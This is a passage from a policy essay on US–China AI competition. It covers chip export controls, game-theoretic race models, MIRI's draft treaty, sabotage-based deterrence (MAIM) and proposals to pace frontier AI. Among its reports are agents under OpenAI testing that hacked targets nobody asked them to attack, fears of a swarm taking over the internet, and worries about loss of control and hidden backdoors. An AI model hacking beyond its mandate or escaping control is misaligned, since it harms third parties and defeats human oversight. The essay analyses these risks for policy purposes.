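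Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the same goal but wants looser controls. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he believes sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while a complete ban would push it to build its own industry. Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, but some members of the Trump administration share it. Even people who see AI as a competition with China therefore disagree about chip controls.

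Catastrophe-minded researchers came to focus on chips for a different reason. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms can cross a border on a memory stick, but a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which fill whole buildings and which only a few companies can make, so a government can count and withhold them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that attacks the controls, traces this idea, known as compute governance, to people working on AI alignment. It cites a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by researchers from GovAI, OpenAI and elsewhere, makes the case at length and warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

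In practice, smuggling makes the chips harder to count. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Huang told House investigators in December 2026 that he didn't dispute that smuggling occurs. Amodei told Schneider that the controls could never have kept a company like DeepSeek from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but could keep it from getting a million.

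Compute governance by itself is a reason to watch large clusters of chips everywhere, since a model that escapes control in Texas is as dangerous as one that escapes in Shenzhen. Cutting off Chinese companies while American ones buy all they can afford requires a further premise. Amodei provides it with a version of Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives more time for safety.

He told Schneider that if the two countries are evenly matched, neither can risk slowing down. Americans who oppose regulation can argue that it would let China jump ahead, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". Racing faster would widen the US lead but leave less time for care, whereas export controls widen it by slowing China. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe.

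His company has since built much of its China policy around this. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Washington could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its controls, and warns that in a close race companies would release models without prudent testing. It gives more space to the competition argument, which concerns the Chinese Communist Party using AI to automate repression and strengthen its army. Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation at Geneva before joining Anthropic, made access to advanced chips the one point he wanted senators to remember (Chhabra (2025)). In a January 2026 essay, which Quartz summarised, Amodei wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Party.

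### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to be careful. Amodei concedes that his plan may be futile. Anthropic's *2028* describes a hopeful scenario in which the American lead simply keeps growing. It recommends closing export-control loopholes, stopping distillation and exporting American AI, but none of these measures would make an American company use a longer lead for safety.

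Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, partly filled the gap. He called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for a government power to block any that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Such a law would force companies to use up some of their lead.

Safety rules might use up little of the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the United States a tenfold advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that's right, the United States doesn't need tighter chip controls to offset those rules. The controls matter more to someone who expects safety to require a pause of months.

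Jeffrey Ding, whose research on sharing weapon locks with the Soviet Union came up earlier, doubts that a large American lead would produce safer AI. His reply to Anthropic, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, cites a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger. But that result concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of a lead, and the same model gives some support to the argument that a lead makes AI safer.

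The model has two teams that know each other's strength and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Let Δ be the leader's head start, measured so that a team gains 1 by dropping every precaution. Let *e* be enmity, which is 0 if a team wouldn't mind its rival safely winning and 1 if it would mind that as much as a disaster. The leader then takes a fraction Δ/*e* of full precautions, or full precautions if Δ is greater than *e*. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would find it worthwhile to take fewer precautions and overtake it.

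In the model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful and hostility makes it less careful, so a policy that doubled both would leave the leader just as careless as before. Nobody can measure either quantity for the United States and China, and real governments don't calculate this way. Still, the model shows why someone who supports the controls for safety reasons can't ignore their effect on relations with Beijing.

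An American AI company's nearest rival may be another American company. If three of them are within weeks of each other, a two-year lead over China gives none of them time to spare. Amodei answers that Congress could slow them all together, because one law can bind every American company. That seems right, but the safety case for the controls then depends on a second law, which a supporter who cares mainly about extinction should want at least as much as the controls.

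### Chips made in China

Huang's warning about Chinese industry should also worry people who don't care about Nvidia's sales. Ding argues that the controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and redirect supply chains in ways that protect it from future controls. Once China makes enough good chips, Washington can no longer deny it access to them. Washington also loses a possible means of verification, because devices that report how a chip is used would be much harder to get into chips that China designs and makes itself.

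Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that China still makes very few good ones. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

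Amodei grants that China will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considers this almost irrelevant because he expects the decisive period for AI to come by 2030. The dispute over Chinese chips depends mainly on this timetable. If it is right, the controls need to last only a few years, and it hardly matters if they eventually prove self-defeating. On a longer timetable, their benefits shrink and their drawbacks grow.

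Ding mocks the short timetable, saying that people have told him since 2017 that AGI was two years away. The joke is less convincing now because, as Amodei points out, AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Ding's better argument comes from his research on electricity, which armies took decades to absorb. He expects AI to transform armies and economies slowly too, however clever the models become.

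Slow military adoption of AI weakens the competition argument for chip controls more than the catastrophic-risk one. If the Chinese army needs ten years to reorganise around AI, the threat from its use of AI is distant, but an uncontrollable AI system could do damage from the data centre where it was trained.

The H200 case is the best recent evidence on whether selling chips would keep China dependent. Washington offered a good chip, and Beijing restricted imports of it even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. One executive at a big Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Beijing seems to want independence more than it wants the chips, which counts against Huang's argument. The controls may be why it wants independence, but even then, relaxing them now would probably not restore the old dependence.

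### What the controls do to safety talks

China used the Geneva talks to protest against the controls, and critics think the controls harm cooperation beyond those talks. The Cairo Review essay argues that global safety rules can't work without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. Ding says that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic claims to want. He accepts that the controls might be justified despite this, but thinks the company should admit the tradeoff.

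Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that talks go best when the United States has a large lead. The evidence is weak, since the Americans already had a lead at Geneva and it helped them little. The Lima statement does suggest that the controls don't rule out every agreement. Anthropic could also say that it means a larger lead than any the United States had then.

The company also expects a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. The controls can provide that leverage only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for Chinese cooperation. A government that shared Chhabra's view of chips as America's main advantage would never relax them, so Beijing could not get the controls loosened by cooperating.

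The charge that safety is a cover for containment has some basis in how the policy developed. According to the Cairo Review, people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reduces Amodei's position to wanting all-powerful AI to have American owners. That summary is unkind, but a Chinese official who reads *2028* will find both a wish for dialogue on safety and a plan to keep Chinese companies a year or two behind.

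Amodei does seem to want Chinese AI to be safe. He told Schneider he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. The US government has little need for a pretext. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, explained the November rule as a defence of sensitive technology and national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that at the December hearing, both the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat accused Nvidia or its overseers of endangering national security. Suspicion therefore falls mainly on the safety advocates who support the controls, who are also the Americans with the most to gain from Chinese trust.

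### The Jacobin charge and the money

In February 2024 the socialist magazine Jacobin blamed the export controls on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors pay for much of the research on AI catastrophes. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* accuses the movement's think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish agenda. It says the October 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, because senior White House officials with ties to the centre had earlier written about using export rules to slow Chinese AI. The Cairo Review essay likewise says that former CSET officials drove the controls and strongly influenced Jake Sullivan.

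The funding itself is not in dispute. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), CSET's main funder, has also supported CNAS, including its report *Red Lines*. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of FLI, were early investors in Anthropic. Between them, the two men helped start or fund FLI, which argued against racing China; CSET, whose former staff worked on the chip controls; and Anthropic, which wants those controls tightened.

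This doesn't show that the donors wanted hostility towards China or told anyone what to write. A funder that wanted researchers to reach one conclusion would be unlikely to back institutions that disagree so much. Open Philanthropy had launched CSET partly because it was uneasy about racing. A foundation may also support an analyst who already thinks China is dangerous, in which case the grant didn't cause the opinion.

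The competition side had its own reasons for the controls. In 2021, NSCAI urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead in chip-making. In a speech at an SCSP conference in September 2022, weeks before the controls appeared, Sullivan linked advanced computing to national security and said the United States needed as large a lead as possible in such technologies. With support like that, Washington might well have restricted chips even if CSET had never existed.

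Jacobin's strongest claim is that CSET directed the controls. That would need evidence, such as a memo or a draft, showing that officials took the controls from CSET's work. A weaker and more plausible claim is that a foundation worried about human extinction paid to train and employ experts on Chinese technology, some of whom went into government and helped design a policy that Beijing regards as hostile. The foundation could bear some responsibility for that policy even if it didn't intend it.

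Ideas also pass between the two sides without any funding. Mahmood's testimony for the America First Policy Institute draws on IAPS research into hidden backdoors in AI models to warn Congress about Chinese sabotage.

### Opposition from people who fear catastrophe

The Cairo Review essay opposes the controls partly because its author takes existential risk seriously. Like Brakel, he fears that a race could provoke a pre-emptive attack, and he adds that China might move against Taiwan, where a single company makes the most advanced AI chips. He also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Amodei told Schneider that he still worries about a race, and sees the controls as a way to escape one.

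PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, doesn't rely on an American lead. Its published answer about China, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, is a treaty that China would also sign, with enough enforcement to assure each country that the others had stopped. For anyone with that aim, chip controls are useful mainly because the US could offer to ease them in return for China's signature, or because they could help enforce the treaty afterwards.

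Few of the larger catastrophe-minded institutions appear to oppose the controls outright, and detailed offers to trade them away are also hard to find. Even Singer, who wants more talks with China, rejects such a trade. One reason may be that people who hope for a treaty lose little by keeping the controls until China is ready to sign, unless the controls are stopping it from signing.

US presidents may lose the ability to relax chip export controls in exchange for a promise from Beijing. The Republican chairs of two House committees want Congress to pass an export-control law before the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Trump could let Nvidia sell the H200 because the executive branch sets the licensing policy, but writing the limits into law could remove that discretion.

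## Proposals to slow, halt or deter development

Chip controls slow down only one of the two rivals. Limits on both are where competition-minded and catastrophe-minded people should disagree most.

In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts this exchange and notes that most critics call a ban unworkable rather than undesirable. These critics argue that each country would gain by carrying on, even if both would be safer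 stopping. Several researchers have used game theory to examine how this could be true if the race might kill everyone in both countries.

### How rivals can race towards a shared disaster

The earlier result that a longer lead makes the leader more careful comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's full model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's care affects safety, and it equals the chance that the winner's AI is safe, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

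Each team reduces its precautions a little to get ahead, the others respond, and this continues until no team gains by reducing them further. How far the teams go depends partly on what they know. Suppose there are two teams, each of which considers the other's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and the range of possible skill is twice as wide as the range of care. By the paper's formulas, both teams take full precautions if neither knows its own skill or the other's. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33%. If each knows both, the chance is 42%, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has good reason to take fewer precautions. Halving the hostility would lower the 42% to 23%, while having five teams instead of two would raise it to 67%.

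This complicates the case for inspections, because inspectors who check that neither country is cheating may also learn how close the two are. If the agreement then collapsed, the race that followed could be more dangerous than one between rivals who knew less. Armstrong and his co-authors point out, however, that secrecy makes trust harder. The teams in their model can't make an agreement, so although it explains why a race becomes dangerous, it doesn't show whether the racers could stop.

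Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take up that question. Like Brakel, they accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing is therefore a terrible idea. They add that AI could bring such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise other countries would keep up, and that such rapid improvement would leave the least time to learn how to control it. They also argue that if China can steal the American work by spying, the lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Even a superintelligence under perfect control would give the few Americans who ran it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

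Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Critics of a ban tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman score mutual restraint at 10 for each country and a mutual race at 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table seems to give the 2 to the country that holds back, which contradicts their explanation and is presumably a slip.) With these scores, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other is doing the same, which means inspections could miss a lot and still be good enough.

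The conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If that score were 12, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low score because they think a lone racer risks provoking a war, losing control of its AI or losing its democracy. Someone who expects a careful American project to go well would choose a high score.

In one of their own examples, the United States is 90% sure that it can control the superintelligence it is about to create, and sees a 20% chance that China will create one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build the superintelligence, accepting a 10% chance of extinction to avoid a 20% chance of Chinese dominance. Inspections that cut the chance of China creating one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

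Roussel and his co-authors model a contest in which losing control may be much worse than winning is good. Two countries each choose between racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, and pausing, which carries none. Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about the technology is low. By the paper's formulas, a joint pause can last once both countries regard loss of control as about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Neither would pause while the other raced until that ratio reached about 8.9. Between those ratios, they could settle into a pause or a race, depending on whether they trust each other.

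In the model, a country that is ahead becomes more willing to pause and its rival less willing, because cutting corners on safety is the rival's best hope of catching up. This result depends on an odd feature of the model, which is that countries that pause keep competing, but with perfect safety, and the leader probably still wins. A real moratorium would presumably suspend the competition. The more a pause protects the leader's position, the more it should appeal to Washington and the less to Beijing.

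Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the fear of losing control of AI is spreading. Their evidence includes open letters, American polls, Biden's executive order and the new safety institutes. Apart from the Bletchley Declaration, hardly any of it concerns the Chinese government, and a joint pause would require both governments to share that fear. Two of the authors are affiliated with FLI, which called for the ban.

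### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates which beliefs matter. It scores the outcomes for one country from 0 for a catastrophe to 1 for winning the race safely. A rival's safe win scores *r*, and an agreement that holds scores *a*.

If the country races, the chance of catastrophe is *p*. If there is no catastrophe, the country wins with probability *w*, and otherwise its rival wins. Racing is therefore worth (1 − *p*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*r*).

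If the country signs an agreement, there is a chance *b* that the rival cheats and gets there first, with the same risk of catastrophe, *p*, as in an open race. Otherwise the agreement holds, and the chance of catastrophe is only *q*. The agreement is therefore worth (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)*a* + *b*(1 − *p*)*r*. Comparing the two, the country should prefer the agreement when

1 − *p* < (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)*a* / (*w* + (1 − *w* − *b*)*r*).

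Let *a* = 0.7, *q* = 5% and *r* = 0.2, so that an agreement is worth much more than losing but clearly less than winning. The table gives the chance of catastrophe above which the country should stop racing and sign the agreement.

| | 30% chance that the rival cheats and wins | 10% chance that the rival cheats and wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of winning a race | 46% | 34% |
| 60% chance of winning a race | 25% | 9% |

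Suppose two American officials agree that racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. The first thinks the United States is almost certain to win, so she wants to race even if inspections are good. The second thinks the race is close, so he wants to sign an agreement if inspections are good and race if they are poor. They could debate the dangers of AI without finding out why they disagree. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar point about inspections, writing that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

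The 34% in the table also depends on the value assigned to each outcome. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any defeat would assign a value close to 1 to every outcome that people survive. If a rival's win is worth 0.9 and an agreement 0.97, the 34% falls to 8%.

If the country that is behind has only a 10% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance that the leader cheats, it should sign even if racing is perfectly safe, provided the agreement is worth 0.7 to it. But if the agreement would keep it in second place permanently, and so is worth no more than losing, it should sign only if the chance of catastrophe is above 34%. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept such a deal, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one.

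The calculation leaves out war, and it assumes that a side that cheats takes the same risks as one that races openly. But it shows what each main proposal would have to change. Better verification lowers *b*, and anything that makes an outright victory less likely lowers *w*.

### MIRI's treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI, the Californian group that wants governments to stop superhuman AI, has drafted the most demanding proposal. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Since nobody knows which advance would produce superintelligence, members would also give up work that brings it materially closer. They could continue, under international supervision, some activities far short of superintelligence. Only members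 could own AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

The draft would also require members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence projects in countries that don't join. MIRI compares the agreement with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty limits the spread of an existing weapon, while the draft is meant to stop superintelligence from ever being built. This gives diplomats one advantage, because they wouldn't have to negotiate an exception like the one that lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

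This kind of supervision requires knowing where the world's AI chips are and what the large clusters are doing, so it relies on the same physical bottleneck that makes export controls possible. The ban on research would be much harder to check, because a few people with a whiteboard can find a better way to train models, and satellites can't detect that work.

Another question is which measures are reasonable. Katzke and Futerman quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They think a treaty would rarely need such threats, because an informed government would not want to build superintelligence. That seems too optimistic, because a treaty has to deal with governments that are badly informed or that think they can control superintelligence even if others can't.

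*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) probably makes the best objection. It breaks down the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The decision to stop requires that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, that a treaty is the best way to avert it, and that countries need the treaty now. The book argues far less fully for the last two.

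The draft treaty's reply on timing is that if nobody can tell which step is dangerous, waiting for a clear warning could mean waiting too long. MIRI wants an agreement strong enough to prevent people from creating superintelligence by accident. The draft offers less argument that a treaty would work better than the alternatives.

People who share MIRI's view of the danger may not need much more. If *p* is 95%, signing is the better choice under the formula even when there is a 90% chance that the rival will cheat and win, since the country's people would almost certainly have died anyway. Someone who puts *p* at 20% needs to know how the treaty would detect cheating. MIRI's policy on China therefore follows almost entirely from its estimate of the danger, and people who don't share that estimate can reasonably reject the policy even if they have no particular wish to beat China.

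### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is unusual in having authors from both sides. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS comes from the catastrophe-minded side and Eric Schmidt of SCSP from the competition-minded one. The third author, Alexandr Wang, is an AI entrepreneur.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence can sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack on its data centres. If every major power knows that its rivals can do this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and they suggest ways to make it more stable.

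MAIM combines the two frames by rejecting an extreme idea from each. The competition-minded idea is to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. The other, imagined by some people who fear loss of control, is to use an advanced AI to destroy the world's AI chips before anyone else can build something worse. MAIM offers competition-minded readers a way to stop a Chinese breakthrough without trusting Beijing, and catastrophe-minded readers a way to restrain the most dangerous projects, including American ones. In the worked example, a country that gets close to winning invites an attack, so the threat of sabotage lowers *w* and makes an agreement more attractive.

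This scheme involves no signed agreement, so countries would have to rely on spying instead of inspections. Katzke and Futerman list energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers as signs to look for, and doubt that the United States could keep a superintelligence project secret from China. But if the model in *Racing to the precipice* is right, watching each other this closely would make rivals more inclined to skimp on safety if they do race.

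Deterrence also needs a threshold that both sides can recognise. Nobody can say which training run would give its owner a decisive advantage, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. A country may therefore attack too late, or attack early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Katzke and Futerman think a country could convince itself that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war.

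A country might also mistake an accident for sabotage. In July 2026 a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into targets nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If American agents broke into a Chinese data centre on their own, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government had sent them.

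*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that rivals already have the means and the motive to disrupt one another's projects, so managing the danger is better than ignoring it. This description is hard to fault, and it gives the two governments a reason to tell each other what they would regard as a threat, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites two commentaries on the scheme. In one, David Abecassis of MIRI sets out the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. The same paper warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, a risk that the two countries would do little to reduce by sabotaging each other's data centres.

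### The letter from the AI companies' staff

The third proposal is much more modest. In July 2026, about a week after the OpenAI agents' attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI may soon do AI research by itself, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

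The letter calls for a means of slowing AI development but does not call for anyone to use it. It sets no limit or date and does not mention China. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, possibly because of the mood in Washington. Over the previous two months, the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, with few published rules. The US government could evidently already slow American AI companies, though only crudely.

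*Pacing the Frontier* is cautiously worded, and a bolder text would probably have lost some of its signatories. The version many readers first saw had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. None of the first twenty people listed works for a Chinese company. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) contrasts the letter with the 2023 call for a six-month pause, which came mostly from outsiders and changed nothing. Mark Zuckerberg, whose own chief AI scientist had signed the new letter, objected on the day it appeared, arguing that talk of doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous.

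Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its research into self-improving AI points to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would have to control it, and offered to work on the tools with other laboratories under American leadership. Gizmodo had already reported in June that both companies wanted an international body to oversee AI.

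Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

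*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, but Altman replied that they need not wait for a waiver or for Congress. He also stressed that pacing development does not mean stopping it. Constantin reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to make its models significantly more capable.

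In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

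### What pacing would achieve

Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how a government would enforce it (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). Vague wording helped the letter collect signatures, but a law or treaty has to be specific. By the end of November there were at least two specific proposals, Amodei's waiting period and a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

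The effects of both are uncertain and probably modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are middle estimates from a model with a wide range of outcomes, but a policy would have to be much stricter to gain Amodei's year or two.

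A cap on this kind of research could do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting it to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster, by about a year. They think even a year's delay is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

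The most serious difficulty is that the American lead over China may be too short for a slowdown. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and even the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would run out long before then. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

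This reverses Amodei's order of priorities. He sees the American lead over China as what makes a slowdown possible, whereas Lifland would use a slowdown as a first offer in negotiations with China. Amodei's plan seems better if a year or two of careful work is enough to make powerful AI safe. If it isn't, a domestic slowdown only postpones the choice between racing China and making a deal with it, and the United States will have a smaller lead when it has to choose.

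An earlier paper, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), partly answers the fear of falling behind. It argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The argument is stronger the more Chinese AI depends on American models. This is uncomfortable for competition-minded people, who often emphasise that dependence when they call for tighter controls.

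A proposed slowdown can look like a trick to Beijing. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic" by September. Some critics quoted in the Chinese press also suspected that the leading companies wanted to change the rules. Amodei's position makes this suspicion more plausible, because he asks for coordination with China but would keep the export controls. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that both countries would slow down but only China would stay short of chips. Salib expects Beijing to refuse a deal like this, which would leave China in second place.

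The companies' best reply is that they accept that China must take part on the same terms. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the pause Anthropic has discussed is conditional, and would require leading laboratories in several countries, including both the United States and China, to stop together under effective verification. The reply would be more convincing if it covered chips as well as research.

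### What inspectors could check

All of these proposals depend on finding out what a rival is doing. Researchers have suggested relying on satellites to spot large data centres, auditors to check company records, whistleblowers to report what the auditors miss, and mechanisms in chips to record how their owners use them. Katzke and Futerman think several imperfect methods together would make a strong system, particularly since a superintelligence project would need some of the world's largest data centres.

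In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Colin Kahl worried that thorough inspections would expose military secrets, a problem that applies to arms control in general. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider it the main reason that arms control agreements are rare. The problem is smallest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence projects would meet both, because the projects would stand out from ordinary AI work and nobody would yet rely on the result.

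Detecting a slowdown by satellite was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. A company can use the same chips to serve customers and to develop the next model. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making its AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. After it slows down, it spends 19% on making its AI more capable and 51% on serving customers. Satellite data would still show the same building using roughly the same electricity.

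Larsen and Dean would therefore have companies disclose how they use their computing power and have independent auditors verify the figures. This has a practical advantage over judging whether each model is safe enough, because American and Chinese inspectors could agree on a percentage without agreeing on what safety means. Two honest experts can read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. Lifland, who also prefers limits on computing power, expects such disputes to be unavoidable given the current state of the science.

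Auditors still need access to the companies, though. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic has begun working, to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. But a bank and its supervisor answer to the same government. It is hard to imagine the United States giving Chinese inspectors an employee's access to Anthropic, or China giving American inspectors the same access to DeepSeek. An international agreement would need tools that confirm a few facts about computing power and reveal little else.

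Such tools are still mostly at the research stage. The signatories of the pacing letter wrote that the world lacks them, and Roussel and colleagues cite the lack of verification mechanisms as a practical obstacle to a moratorium. The smuggling cases show that the United States can't always track its own chips, let alone China's. Countries can make progress before any treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical side. Bucknall and colleagues found that verification is one of the safest subjects for rivals to study together, so even people who expect China to cheat have reason to support the research.

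Good tools would not be enough without political will, and Katzke and Futerman consider the lack of it the bigger barrier. There is some political will in the United States. In a poll cited by the blogger josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, and only 8% said it is too slow. These figures do not show whether Americans would accept a slowdown that China might not observe.

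Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence across many scattered sites or with far fewer chips. A government could then hide a dangerous project among ordinary data centres, and counting chips would no longer reveal much.

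## The official talks of 2026

Any joint slowdown would have to start with the two governments talking, and at the beginning of 2026 they had not held formal talks on AI since Geneva. By the end of November, Trump and Xi had discussed AI at three summits and agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack.

Trump was an unlikely president to engage China on AI safety. His team had shown no interest when Sullivan urged it to continue the Geneva dialogue, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." His administration's choices are therefore good evidence of how much engagement a competition-minded government will accept.

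### From Beijing to the break-in at Hugging Face

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared it with organisations that could use it to protect their systems, and by July 150 organisations in 15 countries had access. None was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

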